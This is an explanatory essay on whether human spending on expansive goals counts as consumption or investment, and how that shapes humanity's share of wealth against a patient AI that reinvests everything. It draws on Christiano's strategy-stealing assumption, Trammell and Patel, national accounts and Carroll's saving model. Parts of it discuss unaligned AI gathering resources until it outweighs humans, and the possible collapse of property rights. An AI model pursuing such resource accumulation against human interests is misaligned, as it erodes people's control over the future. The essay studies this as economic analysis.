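# Human goals that require accumulating resources: consumption or investment?

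## Why the line between consumption and reinvestment matters for humanity's share of wealth

The owner of a fortune can consume the income it brings or reinvest it. Consuming means using resources in a way that leaves the owner with nothing to sell, redirect or put to work again, as with a meal, a holiday or a winter's heating. Reinvesting means buying assets that keep earning a return, such as shares, machines or farmland. Nearly everyone does some of each, and the larger the share they reinvest, the faster their fortune grows.

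The balance between consumption and reinvestment also determines how wealth divides between groups. When two groups earn the same return and one consumes a larger share of its income, that group's share of total wealth shrinks, even if both grow richer every year. Economists have studied this problem among households since the 1920s. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up later because very capable AI could bring an unusual kind of saver into the economy. A patient AI, meaning an AI system (or a firm it manages) that values later results almost as much as immediate ones, would have no personal consumption to pay for and could reinvest almost all its income, whereas humans want to consume much of theirs now. If both own property and earn the same return, the human share of the world's wealth should fall each year, even without theft or violence.

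Much human spending is hard to classify as either consumption or reinvestment. Some people want to settle other planets, give money away on a vast scale, build universities that last for centuries or leave their descendants rich. These goals are expansive, meaning that pursuing them requires acquiring more resources. Food and housing are satiable wants, for which extra resources soon stop mattering. Buying food is clearly consumption, but spending on an expansive goal might be consumption, reinvestment or some of each, and the forecast for humanity's share of wealth depends heavily on which it is.

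### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when humans could expect to hold their ground against unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want. He began with a simple case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that, on average across possible outcomes, at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving things that humans like.

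Another researcher, Jessica Taylor, gave the argument for that hope. She divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has, and assumes that every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does. The groups then differ from the AI only in their aims, so by symmetry each should expect to finish with as much as the AI, which gives humans 99% of the total.

The argument depends on its middle step, which Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain about as much. The name comes from game theory. In certain two-player games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy. The philosopher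 Joe Carlsmith illustrated the assumption in a July 2025 talk with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. The two fight, bargain and gather resources in exactly the same way, and differ only at the end, when the AI makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes something of moral value.

Christiano's assumption is about what he called flexible influence, meaning control over resources whose final use can be decided later. Humans need this flexibility because they have not worked out what they want in the long run. An AI with a fixed goal could commit its resources to that goal at once and lose nothing by its own standards, but a human group that did the same would risk committing them to goals it later rejects. So humans have to match the AI's quantity of resources while keeping their own uncommitted. Money, land and computing power suit this purpose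 much better than a mausoleum does, because they can serve almost any end.

Lack of financial skill need not stop them, because a trustworthy AI could supply it. In the discussion under his post, Christiano described how a person might ask such an AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want." The person would keep control of the proceeds.

Saving is about the easiest AI strategy to copy, because reinvesting all one's income takes no secret knowledge. But a human who copied it fully would never consume anything, and few people would agree to that. The assumption that humans can copy an AI's strategies fails here because people are unwilling to do it, although Christiano thought a weaker concern for the long term would give AI only a one-time advantage.

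Carlsmith described an extreme version of this worry, in which a competitor has "locust-like" values and prizes growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Such a competitor might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip-maker wouldn't do that, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. A competitor with no final use for its resources can therefore follow strategies that nobody with a final use would want to copy. A patient AI is much less extreme, and differs from a human in the share of income it reinvests.

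### Patience and compounding

Patience is how much weight someone gives to later results compared with earlier ones. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) gives the example of a household that values a dollar of consumption next year at 95 cents today. This household is fairly patient and will save if it can earn about 5% a year. Albrecht puts the return that savers typically require at 3 to 5%, after allowing for wear and tear on what they own. A perfectly patient saver would value next year's dollar at a full dollar and would save at almost any positive return.

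Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that differences in patience would divide society into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved a strong version of this in *On Ramsey's conjecture*. Their model has a fixed number of households that live forever, earn wages, own capital and cannot borrow. Each discounts the future at its own rate, and one is more patient than all the others. As capital accumulates, the return on it falls and eventually settles at a level just high enough for the most patient household to keep its capital, but too low for the others to keep theirs. The others run down their holdings, and after some finite date the most patient household owns all the capital and the rest live on their wages.

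The result depends on the model's assumptions. Mitra and Sorger prove it for continuous time, but earlier researchers had found that it can fail when time moves in discrete steps. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin let new people enter the economy with no inheritance. They found that either the most patient people own everything, as Ramsey thought, or less patient people keep some capital too.

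A simpler calculation is enough to see the speed of the process. Let a fortune earn a return r each year, and let its owner reinvest a share s of that income. The fortune then grows at the rate r × s. Let s_h be the share that humans reinvest and s_a the share that AIs reinvest. If both sides earn the same return and live entirely on income from capital, then after t years the ratio of human wealth to AI wealth equals the starting ratio multiplied by

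exp(r(s_h − s_a)t).

The ratio stays constant when the two shares are equal, because the exponent is zero. When humans reinvest less, the exponent is negative and the ratio shrinks by the same proportion every year.

Suppose that humans start with 99 times as much wealth as AIs, as in Christiano's example, and that capital returns 30% a year. If AIs reinvest everything and humans reinvest 95%, AI wealth grows at 30% a year and human wealth at 28.5%. The ratio of human to AI wealth after t years is then 99 × exp(−0.015t), which reaches 1 at t = ln(99)/0.015, or about 306 years. The human share of the total falls slowly at first, to about 96% after a century and 83% after two. It then falls faster, to half at 306 years, about 20% at 400 and about 5% at 500.

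An AI fortune that grew at 30% for 306 years would multiply by about 10 to the power of 40, and it would very probably run out of matter and energy first, so the 306 years should not be read as a forecast. But the example shows how sensitive the result is to the gap in reinvestment. If humans reinvested half their income instead of 95%, parity would come after about 31 years, by which time the AI fortune would have grown roughly 10,000-fold, which is far easier to imagine. A small gap may therefore never matter, because growth could slow before AI wealth caught up, while a large gap could leave humans with a minority of wealth within a generation. Whether the human figure is nearer 95% or 50% depends partly on how one classifies what people do with the rest of their income.

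Humans in these examples keep getting richer, so it is fair to ask why a shrinking share of wealth should bother them. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies. He is surely right about wants that can be satisfied, so long as the owners of the galaxies leave everyone else in peace. But he grants that enough wealth soon turns into power, which is one reason to care about shares. Another is that some people have expansive goals. A person who wants to settle a galaxy cannot do so if a rival already owns it, however comfortable life on Earth has become. People with such goals have the most reason to worry about the human share, and their spending is also the hardest to classify as consumption or investment.

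### What full automation changes

Some families have always saved more than others, yet the thriftiest families of past centuries do not own the world today, partly because heirs squander fortunes and wars destroy them. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stress a second reason, which involves labour. They revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, and think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

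In their account of the past, capital and labour depend on each other. A third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so as the rich save and accumulate more capital, each extra unit earns less. Meanwhile, each hour of work becomes more valuable because workers have more equipment to use, and wages rise even for people who save nothing. In rich countries, capital has historically received between 20 and 40% of total income, and workers have received nearly all the rest.

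Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean a state in which machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work, and might even earn a lot. But production would no longer need them, so an extra robot would be useful without an extra worker. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%. The process that used to correct differences in saving would stop. They conclude that, over time, the world's wealth would belong to those who began rich, saved most, took the right amount of risk and managed to bind themselves and their heirs to the same habits.

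Suppose that AIs reinvest everything and that humans earn wages as well as income from capital. If humans consume exactly their wages and reinvest all their capital income, their capital grows at the same rate as the AIs' and the wealth ratio stays constant. A population that gets 60% of its income from wages can therefore consume 60% of its income and still keep up. The share it can consume falls as wages shrink relative to capital income. Once wages are negligible, all consumption comes out of income that could have been reinvested, and the formula above applies in full.

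Trammell and Patel wrote about inequality among humans and treated AIs as property. Zvi objected that they discussed charitable trusts as a growing class of owner but left out AIs, which he saw as the most formidable savers. If the law lets AIs own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it. He also doubted that property rights would survive such a transformation. If they do not, the stronger party can take what it wants, however much each side reinvests. The formula describes the peaceful case, in which humans keep a legal claim to their wealth but still lose share.

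The assumption of equal returns could also fail if AIs are better investors, but Trammell and Patel give a reason to think that advantage would fade. If AIs end up making everyone's investment decisions, two owners with the same budget for advice will get advice of the same quality. Trammell and Patel do expect larger fortunes to earn more than small ones, since some investments carry fixed costs and are open only to big private investors. That would help whichever side had the larger individual fortunes.

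Albrecht disputes the premise about wages, arguing that capital's share of income could rise a long way without reaching 100%. It would reach 100% only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task, or if the return on capital stayed forever above what savers require, however much capital accumulated. He finds both conditions extreme. Rapid progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, and owners have to earn enough to cover that loss before they gain anything. He thinks capital's share might well settle at 60 or 70%.

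Albrecht's objection is a good answer to the fear that people will have nothing to live on, but a much weaker answer to the fear that they will own nothing. If Albrecht is right, humans keep an income from work, which would let them consume something without falling behind, but would not make them hold on to their capital. In Mitra and Sorger's model, labour never loses its value, yet the most patient household still ends up owning everything.

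The average share of income that humans save might also change. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI capital shifts income towards capital owners, who save a high proportion of it. If so, the human average would rise even if no individual saved a larger share of their income. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households whose share of future AI labour depends on the capital they have accumulated, so they save to improve their position before the AI arrives. Since they all do it, their relative gains cancel out, and the paper compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. But if every human household saved more, s_h would rise and humans as a group would lose share to AIs more slowly.

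### A banquet and a fleet of ships

If the humans who reinvest 95% of their income spend the other 5% on banquets, that spending leaves them with no new assets. Their wealth and the AI's are then equal after 306 years.

The humans could instead spend the same 5% on ships that carry settlers to another world, while the AI again spends nothing. They may then still own the ships, which they could sell or send elsewhere, and perhaps a stake in the land and factories at the destination. If these assets kept their full value and earned the ordinary return, the humans would in effect be reinvesting everything, and the ratio would stay at 99 to 1. If the assets kept half their value, the humans' effective reinvestment rate, which counts such outlays in proportion to the value the spender retains, would be 97.5%, and parity would come after about 613 years. The ships might also prove worthless on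 arrival, which would leave the humans no wealthier than if they had spent the money on banquets.

One hunch is that goals like this make humans accumulate capital anyway. Trammell argued along these lines in a June 2026 conversation that Patel recorded with him and the economist Alex Imas. Someone who always finds a use for more capital, say because they want to explore the universe, will, if rational, save a larger part of their income than someone who soon has all the capital they can use. In the long run, the person who saves more will hold most of the wealth. Patel added that such people already exist, and pointed to Elon Musk's talk of building launch systems on the moon. On this view, they spend a shrinking share of a growing income on things like dinners and houses, and their goal gives them a reason to invest the rest. The most ambitious humans would then behave much like a patient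 AI.

The opposite hunch is that pursuing expansive goals is just very expensive consumption. Zvi writes that many forms of investment are "de facto consumption", and that AIs do not consume in this sense. A person who sends out a settlement fleet because they want to see humans on another world has bought something they wanted, just like someone who hosts a banquet. An AI that put the same sum into power stations would have more to invest the following year. Expansive goals also have no natural limit, so a person's spending on them could keep growing with their fortune, unlike their spending on dinners.

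Lawmakers could face the same problem if they set a minimum rate of spending, which Trammell and Patel consider as one remedy for inequality. The rule would stop heavy savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. They concede in a footnote that some people would try to "spend" in ways closer to investment, such as on research and development. Zvi, who expected such a rule to cause enormous waste, asked what would count as spending. Officials could easily classify the banquet as spending, but they would have to decide whether the fleet satisfied the rule or evaded it.

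## Three ways to draw the line between consumption and investment

An official could classify the settlement fleet using the rule statisticians follow for national accounts. A tax economist would instead consider what the fleet's owner has enjoyed and what they still own. Someone worried about humanity's share of wealth would consider what the owner can still put to other uses. These approaches often give different answers, especially for expansive goals.

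### National accounts

Countries measure gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, by following a common manual, the System of National Accounts. The latest edition, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), updates the manual for a more global and digital economy but keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition. Under that framework, everything an economy produces or imports goes to consumption, capital formation (investment in assets such as machines, buildings and software) or export.

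The United Nations' *Use of income accounts*, a draft chapter of the manual, defines consumption as completely using up goods and services. Final consumption satisfies human wants directly, as when someone eats a loaf of bread. Intermediate consumption uses things up in production, as when a baker turns flour into bread. A purchase counts as fixed capital formation if a producer acquires a produced asset to use in production, repeatedly or continuously, for more than a year. Coal is not a fixed asset, even though it can be stored for centuries, because it can be burned only once.

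In many cases, a purchase counts as investment or consumption depending on whether the buyer is a producer. A laundry that buys a washing machine invests, while a household that buys the same model consumes all of it on the day of purchase. The UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), a set of drafts for a British advisory committee, explains that accountants exclude from production most services that people perform for themselves at home. If they counted the household's machine as an asset, they would have to count all home laundry as production, including washing by hand. They make an exception for housing and treat homeowners as small businesses that produce housing for themselves, so a new house is investment. If a firm sells its van to a family, they record negative investment by the firm and consumption by the family.

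School fees are final consumption too. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the manual accepts that knowledge and skills are assets in a broad sense. But nobody can pay someone else to do their learning for them, so learning is not production and a skill is not a produced asset. The school produces teaching, which the pupil consumes. An employer's spending on staff training is intermediate consumption. The manual acknowledges that some users find this unsatisfactory and encourages countries to compile additional accounts that treat skills as capital.

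Accountants, by contrast, count research as capital formation. In principle, research that brings its owner no economic benefit is not an asset, but where accountants cannot observe a market price, they may value research at cost, including the cost of research that failed. They also value the search for oil and minerals at what the company spent, whatever it found, so a dry well adds as much to recorded investment as a productive well that cost the same to drill. The drafts also list spacecraft as transport equipment, alongside ships and lorries, and count new public monuments as capital formation because their owners typically use them to provide cultural services to visitors.

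The classification also depends on the buyer's legal form. When a charity pays for services and provides them free to households, accountants record the spending as the charity's final consumption, although households benefit. Companies, apart from central banks, have no final consumption. If a company buys food, the food is either an input to its business or part of its employees' pay.

A firm run by an AI would therefore have no final consumption, whatever it bought, and any income it kept after paying its costs, taxes and dividends would be saving. Humans could get the same treatment by forming a company. If a company bought the settlement fleet to carry passengers, the ships would be fixed assets, but identical ships bought by a very rich family for its own voyage would be consumer durables, like the family car. The accountants' line depends on who buys the ships and why, and we can't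 tell from either what the buyer will have left.

### A self-replicating probe in GDP

National accounts also depend on first deciding who can own things. This issue came up when Patel, Trammell and Imas discussed von Neumann probes in their June 2026 conversation. These are hypothetical spacecraft that would travel to another star, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies onward. Patel gave the probe as an example of an agent with an enormous demand for resources, since it can use each solar system it occupies to reach more of them.

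Trammell noted, as a possible technicality, that GDP includes only final consumption goods and investment goods. Patel asked how a probe would show up in it. Trammell imagined that people recognised the probe as a person that owned itself. It might then choose whether to spend a little more on a "baby" probe or on a ballerina's performance, which it hardly valued, but he did not finish the thought. Imas said that for AI beings the answer depends completely on the accounting method. When Patel asked whether labour's share of income could be high in such a world, Trammell thought it possible, "the way we usually count it."

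When a company owns the probe and directs its copying, the manual fairly clearly treats the probe as equipment and each copy as further capital formation, and GDP grows with the number of probes. When nobody owns the probes, their copying fairly clearly isn't production, which requires a household or legal entity that takes responsibility for the process and owns the resulting goods. The UK Statistics Authority's drafts count fish farming as production, but not the unmanaged growth of fish in international waters. Ownerless probes resemble the wild fish, so they could spread across the galaxy without adding to GDP.

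Trammell's self-owning probe is harder to classify. GDP should include its copies if they are its investments, but accountants might leave them out if they are its children, as they leave out human babies. That may explain his answer about labour's share. If statisticians ignored the probes' growth, recorded GDP would consist largely of what humans bought, much of it perhaps from one another. Wages could then look healthy even as nearly all the resources within reach went to the probes.

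### Satisfaction and the change in wealth

Economic theory defines consumption as what yields satisfaction and investment as what provides the means for later satisfaction. On this view, a household consumes its washing machine gradually, through years of clean clothes, rather than on the day of purchase, and the unused part remains wealth. According to the United Nations' System of National Accounts, measuring consumption this way requires imagining a production process inside the home, which it leaves to supplementary accounts.

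Tax theorists turned the idea into arithmetic. In 1921 the American economist Robert Haig described income as the increase in a person's economic power over a period. Henry Simons developed the idea in 1938, and economists now call the result Haig-Simons income:

income = consumption + change in net wealth.

Someone who earns $100, spends $70 on living and saves the rest has an income of $100. So does someone who earns and spends nothing but whose shares rise in value by $100. The definition appeals to tax theorists because it treats the two people alike, although only one of them received any cash. The manual similarly describes disposable income as the most a household can spend on consumption without running down its assets or borrowing. But national accountants record price changes separately, so their measure of income would exclude the second person's gain.

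Rearranging the equation gives consumption as the part of income that has not become wealth. To apply this to the fleet, the official could value the ships and any stake in the settlement at the end of the year, then count the rest of the outlay as consumption.

The difficulty is that people can lose money without enjoying it. A merchant whose cargo sinks, for example, ends the year poorer. Under the theory, this is a business loss, which reduces income, and not consumption. Classifying a loss therefore requires judging why the owner spent the money. If the ships lose half their value in the first year, that is a loss for an investor who hoped to profit from fares, but it looks like consumption for an enthusiast who mainly wanted to see people living on another world. Many founders would have both motives.

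Satisfaction also doesn't show whether wealth has been used up. A collector can enjoy a painting every day for thirty years and then sell it for more than it cost. National accountants class such a painting as a valuable, something held mainly as a store of value, and recognise that owners may enjoy it without using it up. Some people also enjoy having a fortune they don't spend. So even if many investors are buying something they want, as Zvi argues, their fortunes need not shrink. Gifts are also hard to classify, because theorists disagree over whether a gift is the donor's consumption.

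### What the spender still controls

In a contest over shares of wealth, the line between consumption and investment depends on what the spender still controls afterwards and could use for something else. This test is close to Christiano's idea of flexible influence. The spender's motive and enjoyment don't matter. If humans use up $100 and an AI reinvests $100, the AI's share grows by the same amount whether or not the humans enjoyed themselves.

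Control usually goes with ownership, but not always. The founder of a charity may chair its board and direct its money without owning any of it. Someone may have full legal title to a family tomb that has no other use.

Suppose someone spends $100 on a laboratory, a year of a child's school fees or a monument. For the laboratory, $60 pays for a building and instruments, which would sell for $45 at the end of the year, and $40 pays for a year's research. If they own the laboratory through a company, the research also produces a patent worth $10. If they instead give the $100 to a charity whose board they chair, the charity publishes the results and takes out no patent. The monument is a bronze statue on their land that is open to visitors and would sell for $5 as scrap.

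| $100 spent on | National accounts | Haig-Simons | What the spender still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, through a company | $100 investment | $55 wealth; $45 loss or consumption, depending on motive | $55 |
| Laboratory, through a charity | $60 investment; $40 consumption | No wealth left; $100 gift | Up to $45 |
| Child's schooling | $100 consumption | No wealth left; $100 consumption | Nothing |
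| Monument | $100 investment | $5 wealth; $95 consumption | $5 |

The national accounts figures are before depreciation. National accounts classify the statue as investment and the schooling as consumption, although the statue will earn little and the schooling may raise the child's wages for decades. Control can differ from wealth, as in the case of the charity laboratory. The founder has given away the whole $100, but the board could still sell the building and spend the proceeds on other work that the charity's rules permit.

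Whether schooling counts as consumption or investment also depends on whose control of resources is being measured. Parents who pay for it keep nothing they can sell or redirect, but the child gains a skill. That skill could be worth a great deal if Albrecht is right that labour will keep a substantial share of income. Under the full automation that Trammell and Patel describe, it might earn much less relative to capital. An estimate for humanity as a whole should count the child's gain as well as the parents' loss.

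### Retained value and the effective reinvestment rate

Retained value is the value, per dollar spent, of the resulting assets that the spender still controls. It is 1 for ordinary investment and 0 for pure consumption. In the example, it is 0.55 for the company laboratory, at most 0.45 for the charity laboratory, 0.05 for the monument and 0 for the schooling.

Suppose people reinvest a share s of their income in the ordinary way and spend a share e on expansive goals, and let v be the retained value of that spending. Their effective reinvestment rate is

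s + e × v.

This rate replaces the human reinvestment share in the earlier formula for the ratio of human to AI wealth. Suppose humans reinvest 50% of their income, spend 30% on expansive goals and consume the remaining 20%. If their expansive spending retains none of its value, their effective rate is 50%. If it retains 60%, the rate is 50% + 30% × 0.6 = 68%. If it retains all of its value, the rate is 80%.

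With the 99-to-1 start and 30% return used before, AI wealth catches up after about 31, 48 and 77 years respectively. Retained value therefore slows the decline a lot, but it cannot stop it while the humans still consume the other 20%.

The effective rate also helps in judging the minimum spending rate that Trammell and Patel consider, which would extend to individuals a requirement that already applies to foundations. The state could enforce it every year, or over a lifetime by capping inheritances. If the state confiscated any income that people were required to spend but didn't, the rule would work like a 100% tax on saving above a set level. Trammell and Patel call it a "somewhat ham-fisted" version of such a tax, but think its simplicity could be valuable, as could not having to call it a tax.

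Suppose the rule makes rich people spend half their income. Someone who spends that half on banquets and invests the rest has an effective reinvestment rate of 50%. Someone who uses the loophole that Trammell and Patel concede, and instead spends that half on laboratories with a retained value of 0.55, has a rate of 77.5%. If research counts as spending, this person also complies with the rule.

Regulators could exclude whatever national accountants call capital formation, which would rule out most commercial research. But the accounts treat a yacht as consumption, so a family could meet the requirement by buying one and later sell it. Regulators would then have to subtract the proceeds from the family's spending.

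A stricter rule would count only the value that the spender gave up. Each $100 spent on the company laboratory would count as $45 of spending, so a person with an income of $100 who had to spend $50 would need to spend $111 on laboratories to comply. This would close the gap in the rule, but officials would have to value every laboratory, and owners would have an incentive to claim that theirs were worthless.

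A spending minimum could also disadvantage humans competing with patient AI. Trammell and Patel propose it for individuals. If AI-run firms were exempt, the rule would lower the human reinvestment rate and leave the AI rate unchanged.

### Four questions for estimating retained value

The laboratory was easy to value because the example supplied its resale price. Ships on the way to another world have no such price, and neither does a university that its trustees may never sell. Four questions help to estimate retained value in cases like these:

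1. What does the spender still control?
2. Can they redirect it to another purpose?
3. What does it earn, compared with the best alternative investment?
4. What could end their control or destroy the asset?

The answer to the first question should cover only the assets and powers that the spender has after the outlay, such as ships, land, voting shares or a seat on a board. The project's cost is a poor guide to what the spender has, although national accounts use it. The money a founder paid engineers last year now belongs to the engineers, and the founder has only whatever they built.

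Being able to redirect resources matters because people change their minds and circumstances change. An owner who can sell an asset for 70 cents on the dollar keeps at least that much, even if its present use earns nothing. The test is whether the owner could sell, not whether they intend to, since a committed settler may plan to keep the ships. An owner who cannot sell an asset may still be free to redirect its income, as a landlord can with the rent from a building.

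To answer the third question, suppose that each dollar spent buys an asset that pays y a year forever, while the best alternative pays r. If nothing threatens the asset, its retained value in that use is y/r. If the alternative returns 30% a year, a settlement that earns 15% retains 50 cents on the dollar, even though 15% would be an excellent return today. Delay also reduces retained value. At 30% a year, compounded continuously, a project that pays nothing for twenty years must then pay back about $400 for every dollar invested to match the alternative.

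The fourth question brings in risk. A war could destroy the asset, a government could confiscate it, or careless heirs and managers could dissipate it. Let h be the yearly chance of losing everything, over and above the risk in the alternative investment. The owner should then discount future income at r + h, and the retained value falls to

y/(r + h).

A settlement that earns the full 30% but has a 10% chance of failing each year retains 0.30/0.40, or 75 cents on the dollar. If it earns 15% with the same risk, it retains about 38 cents.

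## Fortunes kept for their own sake or for power

A founder who keeps a fortune in company stock does well on all four questions. The founder still owns the shares, can sell them to pay for something else, earns what other shareholders earn and runs mostly ordinary business risks. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, the owner of Facebook. Zuckerberg spends some money on himself, for example on martial arts instructors and on dancers for his wife's birthday, but most of his wealth is Meta stock. He could have Meta pay him dividends to spend, but he prefers that it build more data centres.

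The retained value of such a fortune is a little below 1, because a founder who sold a huge stake quickly would push the price down and may also face legal limits. Chowdhury (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, reports that Musk owns 48.4% of SpaceX but says some of the shares are still subject to conditions. Even so, founders like these reinvest nearly as much as a patient AI would. Their reasons are less clear, as is whether they would continue once they found a use for the money.

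### Carroll's model

In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), the economist Christopher Carroll argued that the richest people cannot be saving only to pay for their own or their heirs' later consumption. Press reports at the time put Bill Gates's fortune at $40 billion. If it earned 10% a year, Gates would have had to spend over $10 million a day to stop getting richer. He would also have had to spend it on things that don't last, because most luxuries rich people buy, such as art, estates and sports teams, are assets they still own.

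Carroll's model therefore gives people a second use for wealth, which is simply to have it. Someone with lifetime resources w consumes an amount c and keeps the rest, k = w − c. Their satisfaction is

c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) + (k + γ)^(1−α)/(1−α).

The first term is satisfaction from consumption and the second is satisfaction from wealth. The parameter ρ sets how quickly an extra dollar of consumption loses its appeal as consumption rises, and α does the same for wealth. If either equals 1, a logarithm replaces its term. A positive γ limits the appeal of the first dollar of wealth, so people with little money may choose to hold none.

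An extra dollar of consumption adds c^(−ρ) to satisfaction, and an extra dollar of wealth adds (k + γ)^(−α). Someone who is poor enough gains more from consumption right up to their last dollar, and keeps nothing. Anyone richer does best by making the two amounts equal, which means that

k + γ = c^(ρ/α).

Wealth is a luxury if ρ is greater than α, meaning that consumption loses its appeal faster than wealth does. The exponent ρ/α is then above 1, so as people get richer, the wealth they keep grows faster than their consumption and makes up a rising share of their resources. If ρ and α were equal, even the very rich would keep only about half.

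Carroll's own example sets ρ = 2, α = 1 and γ = 1, which makes k + 1 equal to c squared. If one unit is $1 million, people divide their resources as follows:

| Lifetime resources | Consumed | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | 0% |
| $5 million | $2 million | $3 million | 60% |
| $11 million | $3 million | $8 million | 73% |
| $109 million | $10 million | $99 million | 91% |
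| $10,099 million | $100 million | $9,999 million | 99% |

The person in the last row has about 93 times the resources of the person in the row above, but consumes only ten times as much. The share kept approaches 100% as resources grow without limit. These are shares of lifetime resources, not of a year's income. Carroll says the pattern also holds in a version with many periods and with income from work and capital. People below a threshold try to spend everything before they die, and people above it save at rates that rise with their lifetime income.

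Estate taxes barely change what the very rich consume in this model. With an 80% tax, the person with $109 million would consume about $10.2 million instead of $10 million. Carroll suggests in his conclusion that most people would behave like the rich if they had the money. If he is right, an AI boom that made everyone much richer would raise the average saving rate even if people's tastes stayed the same.

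Carroll considers the objection, which he credits to the economist Joan Robinson, that economists can explain any behaviour by adding a term to the formula for satisfaction. He answers it with things rich people have said about themselves. The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt, for example, called money "just a way of keeping score." Such remarks are weak evidence about motives. *Musk said money doesn't matter* (Dina, 2026) reports that Musk made that remark in late July and was calling himself a "former trillionaire" within days. But the model works even if people like wealth only mildly, provided that this liking fades more slowly than the appeal of more consumption.

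### Wealth as an end and wealth as power

Carroll suggests that the wealth term may mean people value wealth as an end in itself, or that they value something it brings, such as power or social status. He argues that both motives lead to practically the same saving, so an economist could not use household accounts to tell them apart.

Whether people keep a fortune for its own sake or for power, they enjoy it without using it up, as a collector enjoys a painting. As long as they only hold it, their reasons do not affect how much value it retains.

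The reasons for keeping a fortune matter more when an occasion to spend it arises. Someone who wants wealth for its own sake would defeat the purpose by spending it. Someone who wants power may get much of it without spending, since politicians might defer to a billionaire who could finance their rivals. But they would eventually stop fearing a billionaire who never financed anyone, so power over other people probably requires spending now and then.

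How much wealth an owner needs for status depends on whom they want to outrank. A tycoon who wants to be the richest person alive only has to stay richer than other people. All the tycoons could fall behind AI-run firms together without changing their rank among people. If they counted those firms as rivals, the same desire for status would push them to keep up.

Using power inside a company takes unusually little money, because shareholders keep their shares after voting them. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one class of its stock carries ten votes per share, and Musk expected to hold about 82.4% of all votes after the company's public stock sale in June 2026. He could raise $75 billion from outsiders and still decide nearly everything. Using that power costs him money only if he makes the company do something less profitable than it otherwise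 would.

### Saving to own the AI

Wealth might also bring a claim on AI itself. This is the idea behind *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, where households save to improve their position before the AI arrives. In the model, identical households choose each year how much to consume, how much capital to hold and how much to lend. In some year that nobody can predict, AI replaces all human labour and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Households then divide the AI labour among themselves in proportion to

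(capital owned)^λ.

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and higher values favour the richest even more.

With λ at 0, the interest rate on a one-year loan starts at about 3%. With λ at 1, it starts at 9.85% if households take their expected dates from Ajeya Cotra, who has studied AI timelines, and at 16.34% if they take them from the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave more weight to early dates. Interest rates rise because only capital counts towards a household's share of the AI, so lenders want compensation for giving up the chance to buy capital. Raising λ to 4 makes the contest fiercer but adds little to the two rates, which start at 10.87% and 18.51%.

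The contest leads households in the model to begin by saving around 80% of the economy's output, when they would otherwise run down their capital at first because they expect to be much richer later. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, since even the paper's author, Caleb Maresca, calls the saving rate extreme.

One reader objected online that the model fixes the total amount of labour, so one household can gain AI labour only at another's expense, and extra saving looks like a wasteful race. In reality, the reader argued, savings pay for data centres, which could bring AI sooner and make more of it. Maresca accepted the criticism as reasonable and replied that both mechanisms are probably at work. The objection seems right, judging by what AI companies buy with investors' money. It makes the extra saving look better for humans as a group, since they would own more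 machines and not just compete for a fixed number.

Either way, the motive ends when the AI arrives. In the model, each household's share of the AI's labour is fixed from then on, so extra capital no longer increases it. Humans might therefore have more wealth when advanced AI arrives, but this motive would not keep them saving through the decades in which a patient AI compounds its own wealth.

### What Musk kept after buying Twitter

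In October 2022, Musk bought the social media platform Twitter, which he later renamed X, for $44 billion. Ownership gave him power over the rules of a place where politicians and journalists argue in public. He also presented it to investors as a good business. Unlike a donation to political campaigns, the purchase left him with a company he could sell.

The buyers put in about $33.5 billion of their own and their backers' money, according to InternetUA's *Частка інвесторів X у SpaceX сягнула $100 млрд після серії угод Маска* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of figures from Bloomberg. The company also took on about $13 billion of debt. The retained value of the purchase is the value of the buyers' shares on a given date divided by $33.5 billion.

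It soon fell below 1. The fund manager Fidelity valued its stake below the purchase price, and the banks that had lent the $13 billion did not get rid of the loans until early 2025, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*. Debt magnifies such losses. If the company had been worth half its price, or $22 billion, the owners would have had $9 billion left after subtracting the debt, or 27 cents for each dollar they put in.

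By November 2024 Musk had given the Twitter backers a quarter of xAI, his artificial intelligence company, according to Teslarati. That stake was worth $12.5 billion at xAI's valuation of about $50 billion. In March 2025 xAI bought X in a deal that valued X's shares at $33 billion, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. The owners of X ended up with about 5% of SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026) estimated that they would make a profit of nearly 200% if SpaceX were worth $2 trillion.

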